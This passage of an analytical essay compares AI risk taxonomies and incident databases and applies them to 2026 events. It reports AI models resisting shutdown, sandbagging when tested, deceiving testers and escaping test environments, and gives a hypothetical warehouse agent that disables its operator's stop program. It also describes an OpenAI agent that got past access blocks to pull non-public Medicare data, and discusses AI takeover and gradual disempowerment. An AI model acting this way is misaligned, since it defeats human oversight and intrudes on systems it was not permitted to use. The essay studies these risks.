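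### An agent that resists correction

TC260 has changed how it treats loss of control more than almost any other risk. In 2024 it listed "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" under ethics. The entry covered systems that copy themselves, become self-aware or try to seize control from humans. The matching measure, emergency controls for AI in key sectors, would not cover an experimental model in a laboratory.

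Version 2.0 added an appendix on trustworthy AI that begins with the need for humans to keep the final decision. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 also proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These controls help only if the AI system can't disable them.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats resistance to human control as something models already do. It cites industry reports that some models changed or disabled shutdown scripts to finish a task, and that others deliberately did worse when they detected a test. The framework now classifies deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing instructions as inherent risks, in the same group as invented facts. In the preface, TC260 also warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that its speed and direction might exceed human control.

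Other parts of version 3.0 cover the same behaviour. Suppose an agent that manages a warehouse's orders disables the program its operator uses to stop it. The agent's refusal to be stopped is an inherent risk of the model. If the operator gave the agent more access than it needed, the case also fits the new group of agent risks in the application class, which includes excessive permissions. If people can no longer regain control at all, it is a derivative risk, because TC260 names escape from human control in its introduction to that class.

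One event can therefore belong to all three classes. The classes suggest different people who could have prevented it. The developer could have trained the model better, and the operator could have limited its access. But anyone who had to assign the event to one class would lose some of that information. TC260's examples also overlap. Its inherent risks include models that escaped from a test environment and broke into real systems to improve their scores, while its application risks include tests in which models carried out attacks and got past the limits of the test environment.

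Chinese terminology may be part of the reason. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no definition of loss of control for AI in the Chinese literature. It gives the term two senses: a system stops working according to rules or human wishes, or people lose the ability to manage it. The warehouse agent meets the first sense when it disables the program, but it meets the second only if the operator can't stop it another way, such as by cutting off its power.

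### Threats to the state

The 2024 list includes risks to citizens' lives and property, national security, "ideological security" and the traditional social order. To protect the social order, TC260 proposes preventing discrimination and having emergency controls in key sectors. Neither measure obviously addresses changing views on having children, and TC260 doesn't explain why such a change would be harmful.

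Western lists cover some of the same events but usually describe the harm differently. A foreign fake news campaign could count as cognitive warfare in TC260's list and as harmful manipulation in the EU's code. A domestic campaign that used AI to criticise the government might count as a threat to ideology or social order in China, but Western lists would normally include it only if it involved deception or some other harm.

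TC260 also lists a supply chain risk, warning that "certain countries" may use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. Version 3.0 keeps the warning. The 2025 International AI Safety Report had no direct equivalent, and its nearest entries were market concentration and the research divide between countries. A list written in Washington could count the same restrictions as a way to reduce risk.

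TC260 classes these restrictions as inherent risks, although they arise from another government's policy rather than a flaw in the technology. The matching technical measure is to consider suppliers' security and repair flaws in hardware and software, which would not replace supplies that the restrictions block. The policy measures are more relevant because they include diversifying suppliers and developing chips jointly.

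None of the 26 risks in version 1.0 explicitly concerns a government using AI to monitor or censor its own citizens. The MIT repository has a subdomain that includes surveillance, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn of governments using AI to make their power permanent. But Western definitions of risk can also exempt governments, as California's definition of catastrophic risk does by excluding lawful activity of the federal government.

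### How analysts read the framework

Foreign analysts tend to think China's priorities are narrower than its long list of risks suggests. Sheehan and Singer count nearly 30 risks in version 2.0 but point out that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules. They expect this to continue, with more attention than before to weapons and loss of control. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a similar analysis by the Asia Society, an American organisation, which says control of information comes first in China's unwritten ranking of risks.

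Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, instead emphasises that version 2.0 brought existential risks into policy, including weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI, as quoted by Sheehan and Singer. He told China Daily, a state newspaper, that the framework also brought China closer to international norms. The two readings are compatible, since a government can add catastrophic risks to its list and still enforce its content rules most strictly.

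The standards that followed are better evidence of priorities than the list. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. By October 2025, standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force. Labels help identify disinformation, but they also serve the state's interest in controlling what people read. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

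Version 3.0 could have similar effects. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. Chinese companies therefore have reason to follow the list before any part of it becomes law.

Researchers outside the committee also use the basic division. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, criticise existing classifications of language-model risks as fragmented and propose their own, which also divides risks into inherent and application risks. They add standard cards for describing real cases and a method for grading risks as high, medium or low. Leone de Castris, in *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, written for Britain's Alan Turing Institute, combines TC260's framework with American and international ones.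 The resulting table has a technical layer and an application layer, but "discriminatory and harmful outputs" appear in both, much as discrimination does in TC260's list.

### Comparing lists across languages

The MIT review included only English-language documents. This rule would exclude a classification published only in Chinese, though not TC260's framework, which has an official English translation. The repository's percentages therefore describe only what English-language documents cover. A low percentage for ideological security or foreign export controls would not show that few people regard them as AI risks.

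Adding translations would only partly solve the problem, because coders would be sorting the translator's words. In the English table of contents of version 3.0, the third class is translated as "secondary" risks in one chapter and "derivative" risks in the next, although the Chinese term is the same. The MIT team's coders relied on each document's wording, so a translator's choice of word could affect how they coded a risk. A fair comparison would need coders who can read the original documents, and categories that don't come entirely from English-language lists.

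## What happens when the categories are applied to real incidents

Most of the lists described so far classify problems that might occur. To apply them to real events, researchers often use the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news stories and other reports. Contributors submit the reports, and editors group those about the same event into one numbered incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025) that near misses, such as a self-driving car running a red light without hitting anyone, also count as incidents.

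The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* names three schemes that outside groups have applied to incidents in the database. Those groups, not the database's editors, are responsible for the results. The table shows what each scheme records and how it would probably describe an incident in which a warehouse robot ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers.

| Scheme | What it records | The warehouse robot |
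|---|---|---|
| CSET, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Who or what was harmed, whether the harm is tangible, and whether it happened or only could have | Tangible harm that occurred; number of people injured |
| Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) | The system's goal, its technology and the technical cause of the failure | Handling goods; the robot's likely technology; the likely reason it hit the can |
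| MIT's causal and domain taxonomies | Entity, intent and timing; one domain and subdomain | AI, unintentional, after deployment; lack of capability or robustness |

CSET counts something as AI harm only if it is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. Two annotators classify each incident separately and, under the instructions on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, can answer "maybe" to many questions. GMF's annotators mark each technical label as "known" or "potential" and attach the passage that supports it. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, they marked one common image-recognition technique as known in 47 incidents and potential in 39.

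Careful labeling is slow. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. A language model assigned the MIT labels, which cover 988 incidents on the database's MIT page. GMF is designed to identify technical failures, so it doesn't suit every incident. For example, a deepfake made to deceive people may involve software that worked perfectly.

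### Why press reports are a selective sample

Journalists cover only some of the harm that AI does, and only some of their stories reach the AI Incident Database. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, told TIME in January 2026 that all the reporting worldwide is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people experiencing AI harms. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, add that databases built from news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widely spread harms. The AI Incident Database (2026) grouped only five of the 148 incident numbers added from May to July 2026 under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms.

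This selection affects how the incidents are distributed across the categories. MIT's labels place 97% of the 988 incidents after deployment and 2% before, whereas the published lists in MIT's repository place 13% of risks before deployment. Reporters seldom see what happens inside a company before a release, so the difference may reflect their access more than when things go wrong.

Counts are also hard to interpret because a rise can come from more harm per use, more use or more reporting. Mengesha and colleagues looked for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. But three of the 12 were safety tests and three were composite accounts. One of the composites was based on figures from OpenAI about its users. The language model used to search the database estimated that the 12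 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations.

Incident counts also depend on how editors decide what counts as one incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues ask whether this is one incident or a separate incident for each family. The database has one entry for the scandal, so a simple count gives it the same weight as a single offensive translation.

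### MIT's incident tracker

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker classifies 1,600 incidents from the database, according to its page *How is AI harming us?* In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) explains that MIT's own taxonomies have no specific categories for physical injury, financial loss or property damage, which policymakers are likely to ask about, so he added a severity scale based on CSET's types of harm.

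The current scale, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, has 13 categories of harm. Ten come from CSET's work, and the three newer ones are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each category has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. One incident can score in several categories, and Mylius doesn't treat the same level as equally bad in every category.

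A language model classifies the incidents. In the 2025 version, it first summarised the reports, identified the harms and chose the risk categories. It then rated severity in a separate step, using only a structured list of the harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents still had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

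The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* reports that the tool now agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The evidence is a pilot study with ten incidents and two reviewers. The reviewers did not agree closely with each other. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU AI Act's risk tiers. Matching the reviewers' level of agreement on severity is therefore a low standard for the tool.

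Four of the eight models initially agreed with the consensus on the EU tiers less often than chance would predict. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the models' reasoning, especially where they had gone wrong, and proposed clearer instructions. With these instructions, it matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on all the taxonomies. But this test used the same ten incidents that had guided the changes. The Initiative plans to check later versions on incidents reserved for testing.

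Since an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the share of incidents in the high-risk tier has fallen from 35% to 26%, and the share in the prohibited tier has risen from 3% to 5%. New incidents, a revised classifier or both could explain the changes.

The Initiative warns that rating incidents one at a time misses harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. Even if thousands of companies replaced their translators, few of those decisions would make the news, and each would probably receive a low rating.

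### Developers, researchers and the news

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* compares recorded incidents with the risks that developers and researchers write about. Its data on developers comes from model cards, the documentation pages that accompany AI models. In July 2024, the researchers collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract risks from the 2,672 cards with unique text, then removed repetitions by hand, which left 2,863 distinct risks.

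They sorted the developers' risks and 869 incidents into MIT's seven domains, again using GPT-4o. For researchers' views, they used 967 entries from MIT's repository, which its team had already coded. Developers concentrated on discrimination and toxicity (44%) and on system failures and limitations (37%). These two domains accounted for 27% and 24% of incidents, respectively. The table shows the other five domains.

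| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* concludes that developers and researchers both give too little attention to fraud and manipulation, a subdomain of malicious use that made up 15% of incidents. In one example, scammers used deepfake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. The figures for malicious use as a whole support this conclusion much better for developers than for researchers, whose figure of 17% is not far below the 22% of incidents.

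The developers' percentages partly measure how often warnings were copied, because for the comparison the researchers counted all 37,401 mentions of risks, including duplicates. If thousands of people pasted the same warning from a popular model's card, it was counted thousands of times.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* also interprets the gaps unevenly. It treats researchers' interest in social and environmental harm as foresight, because such harm develops slowly and the news tends to miss it, but it treats their lower share for fraud as a blind spot. News coverage could explain both gaps, since a deepfake scam with a victim, a date and a sum of money is easier to report than a gradual fall in wages.

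### Sorting incidents by a list of security risks

OWASP, a community of software-security practitioners, publishes a top ten list of risks for applications built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), who both help lead the OWASP project, tested 20 candidate entries for the list against 6,639 incidents. Most came from databases of software vulnerabilities, and 342 came from AIAAIC, a collection of AI controversies.

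Three language models separately assigned each incident to an entry in the OWASP list or marked it as out of scope. By consensus, they marked 2,394 incidents (36%) as out of scope. These included cases of discriminatory hiring tools and face-recognition systems that misidentify people, which cause harm but are not security weaknesses in a language model. The list isn't meant to cover such incidents, so an organisation that used it as a general list of AI risks would miss them.

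The models applied some entries much more reliably than others. They were right 93% of the time when they filed an incident under prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to a model, but only 13% of the time when they filed one under weaknesses in the numerical representations that systems use to search text. They often confused these weaknesses with corrupted training data. They also struggled to separate prompt injection from the exposure of a model's hidden instructions, because attacks often involve both.

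Deepfakes caused a different problem because they can fit three entries at once. A fake political video is misinformation because its content is false, weaponized abuse because someone made it to do damage, and a "cross-modal safety bypass" if it gets past a filter by using video. If the classifier tends to choose one of these entries, that entry's count rises and the other two fall. Misinformation ranked second in the incident data but 13th among OWASP's experts, and Lambros and Wilson attribute part of that gap to this overlap.

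Their answer key is also open to question, because a single reviewer decided the correct labels for 1,200 incidents. The reviewer at first disagreed with the models' consensus in 75% of cases, and after seeing the models' votes still overruled it in 553 cases, or 46%. Lambros and Wilson attribute this to ambiguous categories, but without a second reviewer nobody can tell how much of the disagreement came from one person's judgement instead.

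### Why coders disagree

Some disagreements come from vague categories. In MIT's pilot study, clearer instructions improved the models' answers on the EU tiers for the same incidents, which suggests that wording was part of the problem. A category can need rewriting even when overall agreement is good. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies how organisations respond to incidents, two annotators had a kappa of 0.76 overall but only 0.17 for "conflict of interest protections".

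Coders may disagree because a report leaves out facts, and better definitions can't fix that. If a news story says only that a child fell ill after a parent consulted the pharmacy chatbot, one coder may assume that the chatbot gave the wrong dose and another that the parent misread it. Mylius traced some of the widest gaps between human and machine ratings to sparse or inconsistent reports. With GMF's "potential" label, annotators can at least mark a classification as an informed guess. Paeth and colleagues point out that some facts can never be recovered, for instance if a company's logs no longer exist.

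Other disagreements would remain even with clear definitions and complete reports, because some incidents belong in several categories. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* found that GPT-4o matched the MIT team's choice of domain for 83% of the repository's entries, and that many of the mismatches were not clear errors. One entry covered the risks of false information, discrimination and privacy leaks in a single sentence. The MIT team filed it under discrimination and GPT-4o filed it under misinformation, and both choices were reasonable.

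Allowing several labels is the obvious way to handle overlap. *RiskNet*, which groups about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 incidents, gives each incident one EU risk tier and one causal code, but as many domains as apply. It can record a political deepfake as both misinformation and misuse. But the single causal code must still be either human or AI, even when both contributed.

Coders may also choose only one category when several are allowed. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports this problem in a multi-label task, where annotators filed conversations under financial harm, for example, without also considering non-violent crime.

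The causes of disagreement often occur together. For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two researchers checked a model's labels on 60 Reddit posts about AI harms and agreed on 72% of them. The paper attributes the disagreements to both unclear posts and categories with fluid boundaries. The 72% figure doesn't show how much each cause contributed, so it doesn't help in deciding whether to rewrite the categories, gather more facts or allow more labels.

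### Why high agreement is not enough

Coders can agree closely even when a taxonomy is useless. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting by whether an incident happened on a prime-numbered day, which coders would do with almost perfect agreement. Agreement can also be high because of how the coding was done. *RiskNet* reports a kappa of 0.74 between experts on 2,285 incidents, but the experts were reviewing labels that a language model had already suggested, so some of their agreement may come from accepting the same suggestion.

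Filtering reports can also make incidents easier to code. *RiskNet* counts a report as an incident only if it identifies an actor, an AI system, a type of event, and a time or place. About two thirds of the risk-related reports fail this screening. The rest are easier to match and label, but they probably wouldn't include a report on the slow decline of a profession.

A category that fits nearly every incident also produces high agreement but provides little information. The model that labelled the full *RiskNet* dataset was right about timing in 94% of test cases, but its F1 score, which drops when a model fails on rarer answers, was only 0.34. When almost every incident happens after deployment, a classifier can be accurate by giving that answer nearly every time.

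*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that its author and one other engineer agreed on all 20 incidents they labelled with a taxonomy of AI failures (a kappa of 1.00). The engineer had marked four as ambiguous. In two of these, a model invented legal advice or citations, so the incident could be classified by its cause, a false output, or by its consequence, legal liability. Both people chose the consequence. Despite their agreement, a developer who searched the collection for false outputs would miss these two cases.

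## Where the classifications disagree, overlap and leave gaps

These schemes can classify the same facts very differently, as three events from 2026 show: a break-in by an AI agent, a propaganda campaign and a shortage of office jobs.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June an OpenAI agent broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Its task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it turned to the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the Australian authorities that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects "minor" but the incident "completely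 unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

In October, OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind a Russian influence campaign in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the operators ran a fake research centre whose local staff apparently didn't know who employed them. ChatGPT helped the operators forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials.

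The facts of the third event are less certain. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) reported an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap comes mostly from companies not hiring people, rather than dismissing them. The researchers name AI as a possible cause, but higher interest rates or excessive hiring just after the pandemic could also explain part of the gap.

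The table shows where each scheme would probably put the three events, assuming AI caused the job shortfall. Several schemes cover only very large harms, so for those it shows where a much larger event of the same type would go. It leaves out lists made for narrower purposes, such as software security or rules for customers.

| Scheme | Medicare breach | Russian campaign | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
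| DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy | No clear place | Malicious uses | Socioeconomic harms |
| Shelby and colleagues | No clear place | Social-system harms | Allocative or social-system harms |
| Critch and Russell | Worse than expected, or wilful indifference | Weaponization according to the text; wilful indifference according to the tree | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AIs or organizational risks | Malicious use | AI race |
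| MIT's causal taxonomy | AI; intent disputed; probably before deployment | Human, intentional, after deployment | Human or "other"; intent disputed; after deployment |
| MIT's domain taxonomy | AI pursuing its own goals, or dangerous capabilities | Disinformation, surveillance and influence | Inequality and worse jobs, or devaluation of human effort |
| International AI Safety Report | Malfunctions | Malicious use | Systemic risks |
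| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment or mistakes | Misuse | Structural risks |
| Uuk and colleagues | Control or security | Democracy or information | Economy |
| EU code of practice | Loss of control or cyber offence | Harmful manipulation | At most a risk to consider |
| California and New York | Cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | None | None |
| Tracked categories of the three AI companies | Cybersecurity at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Probably none | None |
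| China's TC260 | Inherent and application risks | Application risks | Derivative risks |
| CSET | Probably intangible harm | Doubtful | None |

### Cause or harm

The Medicare breach is hardest to place in schemes that sort by type of harm because, as far as anyone knows, no patient lost money, health or privacy. Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy would have a heading for it if the agent had taken patients' records. The breach is easier to classify by cause, which requires knowing only what the agent did and why it was able to do it.

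The missing jobs, by contrast, are easier to classify by harm than by cause. Being unable to find work is a recognisable harm, and nearly every general list has an entry for it. But the jobs are missing because thousands of companies each decided not to fill some posts, so a taxonomy that sorts by cause has to put them under a heading for harms that no single actor caused, such as "diffusion of responsibility" or "structural risks".

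Even a list of harms from AI depends on a judgement about what caused them. If interest rates explain the whole shortfall in jobs, it doesn't belong in the table. Some schemes include a test for this. CSET counts a harm only if it is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour, and nobody can trace a particular unfilled post to a particular system.

The Russian campaign raises the same question in a milder form. Nearly all the schemes that cover it agree that people misused an AI system, but AI may have made only a modest difference. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian accounts seemed to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. Antoniuk adds that much of the fake centre's published work appeared to be original research by its human staff. OpenAI concluded that the campaign resembled campaigns from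 before AI, with some of the work made easier. An analyst who classifies the whole campaign as AI misuse therefore attributes to AI many effects that the operators could have achieved without it.

The campaign's classification under Critch and Russell is contested because their text and their decision tree treat misuse by outsiders differently. Under the text, the campaign might be state weaponization, although OpenAI linked it to a Russian organisation without attributing it to a specific actor. Under the tree, it would count as "wilful indifference" because OpenAI released its models despite knowing that propagandists might use them. That is a harsh label for a company that looked for the operators and banned them.

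### Whether an AI can be the cause

Taxonomists also disagree about whether an AI system can itself cause harm or is only a means by which people cause it. Hendrycks and colleagues have a category for harm that originates in the system itself, while Critch and Russell's 2023 tree always traces harm back to people. MIT's coders can list either AI or people as the cause, but they follow the wording of each source.

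Reports on the Medicare breach describe it differently. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the Australian government referring to "a rogue AI agent" that "had infiltrated government websites", and cites a Reuters report that OpenAI called the incident unintentional. A coder who read only the government's statement would probably record an intentional act by an AI, while one who read only OpenAI's might record an unintentional act, perhaps by a human organisation. Both statements can be true, since OpenAI may not have intended what its agent was trying to do.

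The AI Incident Database avoids part of this problem by recording each party's role. Its entry lists OpenAI as both the developer and the deployer of the agent, and Services Australia, which runs the website, among those harmed. These roles stay the same whether or not one regards the agent as an independent cause.

Australian officials have suggested a similar legal solution. Under a proposed "failure to prevent" offence, described by Information Age, a company could be guilty if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The wording makes the company responsible for conduct it attributes to the model. A prosecutor would have to show what the company failed to do, but might not have to establish the model's intent.

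### What "intentional" means for a machine

There is some evidence that the Medicare agent's access was intentional in MIT's sense, as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The AI Incident Database summarises reports that the agent got past repeated access blocks. According to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, published in part by Information Age, the model found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password, then created a small test file and read it back. An agent is unlikely to take all these steps by accident.

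But the agent could have entered the server on purpose without knowing that it lacked permission, and could have known that without wanting to hurt anyone. Shah and colleagues would call the breach misalignment if the agent knew that its developer would object, and a mistake if it took the blocks for technical faults. Critch and Tsimerman's definition requires an intent to kill, which nothing in the reports suggests. The same break-in can therefore be intentional under one definition, unintentional under another and undecided under a third.

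Intent is equally hard to judge for the missing jobs, even though people made the decisions. A manager who uses software instead of hiring a junior analyst means to leave that post empty, but doesn't mean to cause a national shortfall of 1.5 million posts. A coder could record the single decision as "intentional" and the total as "unintentional", and MIT's scheme has no rule about which of the two is the event.

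### Risks and sources of risk

The break-in required the ability to find and exploit a weakness in a server. OpenAI and Google DeepMind track that ability as a risk category, and MIT's domain taxonomy has a subdomain for dangerous capabilities. The EU's code instead lists capabilities among the sources of risk, and uses "cyber offence" for what the capability might lead to.

The EU's arrangement is clearer for estimating probabilities. The ability to break into servers is a hazard that testers can measure in advance, but the risk also depends on the safeguards around the model and the security of the servers. The Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards, so a score for its ability alone would have understated the danger. For a company deciding when to add safeguards, however, ability is more practical to track.

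The schemes differ in the same way over competition between developers. It is one of Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources of catastrophe and one of MIT's 24 subdomains, while the International AI Safety Report discusses it among the difficulties of risk management. A race does no damage by itself, which is a good reason not to list it beside cyberattacks and lost jobs. But if a list contains only outcomes, a reader may never consider measures that would slow a race and so make many harmful outcomes less likely. Listing sources separately, with links to the outcomes they contribute to, solves both problems but makes the scheme more complicated.

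### Three meanings of timing

When people classify risks by "timing", they may mean the stage of a system's development, how soon they expect the harm, or how quickly the harm unfolds. These can vary independently.

The Medicare incident is hard to place in MIT's causal taxonomy, which records whether a risk arises before or after deployment. The agent was internal, and according to Information Age, OpenAI found the incident while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". This suggests that it happened before deployment. But the agent was already working on the open internet, where it could affect outsiders, and the AI Incident Database lists OpenAI as its deployer. The distinction between before and after deployment made more sense when a model under test could do little outside the laboratory.

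People usually call a risk "near-term" or "long-term" according to **how soon they expect the harm**. These labels go out of date, as DeepMind's label for scams did within a year, so they are useful only with the date they were assigned.

**How quickly a harm unfolds** matters most in law and company policy, since California's definition and OpenAI's criteria both give more weight to sudden harms. The Medicare break-in was over in about an hour, while the job shortfall has built up over years. A sudden harm can still go unnoticed for some time, as OpenAI took almost two months to identify the break-in and almost another month to report it.

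When a harm occurs is separate from how quickly it develops, but writers often treat present harms as slow and future ones as sudden. Lost jobs are a present harm that builds gradually, but a scammer can already empty a bank account in minutes. A danger that is decades away might also build up slowly from now until then.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy, applies the difference in speed to existential risk. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she distinguishes two paths to a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover. On the *decisive* path, an abrupt and overwhelming event causes the catastrophe, typically a takeover by an AI system far more capable than people. On the *accumulative* path, many smaller harms from AI weaken society and make one another worse, until a shock that a stronger society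 would have survived causes irreversible collapse.

Suppose years of AI-written propaganda have left people distrustful of official advice, automation has reduced tax revenue, and hospitals and banks depend on the same few models. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity for several weeks. People ignore emergency instructions, the government can't afford repairs, and the backup systems fail together. Under California's definition, the attack might count as a catastrophic risk, but the earlier changes that made it so deadly would not.

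If Kasirzadeh is right, enough of the harms on DeepMind's list can together produce the catastrophes on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. Rating each incident on its own would miss this connection, so a scheme would have to rate severity partly by what else had gone wrong.

An accumulative catastrophe requires damage to build up faster than societies can repair it, and they have survived propaganda, recessions and large power cuts. A defender of the category could answer that AI might increase several pressures at once and weaken the institutions that do the repairs, but nobody has measured how fast the damage or the repairs would happen. The category could also become too broad. If any harm might contribute to a collapse, calling one "accumulative" doesn't help a government decide which to deal with first. To be useful, the category would need to specify which harms reinforce which others.

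### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow path to catastrophe that requires neither a hostile AI nor a sudden final event. It starts from the fact that large institutions have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. This dependence gives people influence beyond their votes and purchases, because an institution that treats them too badly stops working.

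AI could gradually remove that dependence. A company that replaces its staff with AI no longer has to worry about strikes. A government that raises most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to care whether citizens are educated or content. Political scientists have made a similar argument about states that depend on oil revenue. The changes reinforce one another, since economic power shapes politics and culture, and both shape the rules of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose influence over the institutions they depend on, and they count that as an existential catastrophe even if nobody intends it.

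Critch and Russell's story "The Production Web" has the same structure as gradual disempowerment, but Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument beyond companies. Few schemes have a single category for this risk. MIT's domain taxonomy spreads it across loss of human agency, concentration of power and devaluation of human effort. The International AI Safety Report covers it only in part, and no company tracks it.

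There are several replies:

- **People can keep power without working.** Pensioners vote and own property, and governments respond to them. The counter-argument is that laws protect those rights, and that the people and institutions enforcing the laws have so far needed human cooperation. Whether rights would outlast that need is the main point in dispute.
- **Well-aligned AI could help people notice the danger.** An honest AI adviser might warn its user about a harmful policy and help citizens organise against it. This would help with ignorance, but less with competition, because a company that kept its human staff on an adviser's recommendation could still lose to one that didn't.
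- **Governments can change course.** They can tax automated companies, share out the proceeds or require human decisions. They would have to act while voters still had enough influence to make them, so this reply depends on how early people recognise the problem.

The missing white-collar jobs fit the first step of the argument but are weak evidence for the rest. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, unemployed graduates can still vote, and 1.5 million jobs are a small part of the American labour market. Evidence for disempowerment would have to show that governments or companies respond less to people as their need for people falls.

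### What the lists leave out

Two studies from 2026 looked for gaps by building a new taxonomy from the bottom up and comparing it with published ones. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents in the workplace. They had a language model write 8,356 short scenarios of what could go wrong, based on descriptions of 2,078 job tasks from an American government database. They added 233 real incidents and failures, then extended an existing taxonomy until its categories, 15 in the final version, covered all the scenarios and cases.

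They checked each category against ten established classifications, including Critch and Russell's tree, MIT's repository and the schemes of CSET and Shelby and colleagues.

| Workplace category | Result in the ten classifications |
|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | Full match in nine |
| Physical risks | Full match in seven |
| Psychological and social risks | Full match in six |
| Erroneous actions by agents | Full match in two |
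| Manipulative behaviour by agents | Full match in two |
| Strategic failures | No full match; absent from seven |
| Operational failures | No full match; absent from eight |

The gaps at the bottom are easy to explain. An operational failure, such as a halted production line, mainly hurts the company that uses the agent, and most of the ten classifications concern harm to people or society. A factory manager needs the category, while a human-rights lawyer may not. La Malfa and colleagues say that the two classifications with a full match for manipulative agents were built specifically for agentic systems. This is true of Hammond and colleagues' paper on multi-agent risks, but MIT's repository covers AI in general.

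In a second test, 26 workers each sorted five scenarios under three taxonomies. When they used MIT's seven domains, they put 52% of the scenarios under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". A family doctor complained that this label emphasised the technical failure when the danger was a patient getting the wrong medicine. The same objection would apply to the pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose of fever syrup.

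The workers rated the new taxonomy slightly easier to use than the one it extended (5.75 against 5.46 on a seven-point scale). They preferred it in 54 comparisons and the older one in 30, with 46 ties. But the test favoured the new taxonomy because the scenarios came from a pool like the one used to build it. The 52% is more useful because it shows that a broad category obscures differences workers care about. It doesn't show how common any of these risks are, though, because a language model wrote most of the scenarios.

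*Move Fast and Mend Things* based its categories on people's complaints. Its researchers used a language model to find 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and to group the complaints into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. Two researchers then compared these with MIT's 24 subdomains. They judged that the complaint categories covered 13 of the subdomains, partly covered eight and left out three: concentration of power, environmental harm, and AI welfare and rights.

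There were posts on the three missing subjects, but too few to form their own category. More than 70% of all posts concerned harm to the person writing. People can easily describe a wrongly banned account, but they can rarely connect a higher electricity price or a loss of political influence to a particular AI product. Some of the partial matches are also generous. For example, the researchers matched MIT's "competitive dynamics", which concerns developers racing each other, with complaints about exaggerated marketing.

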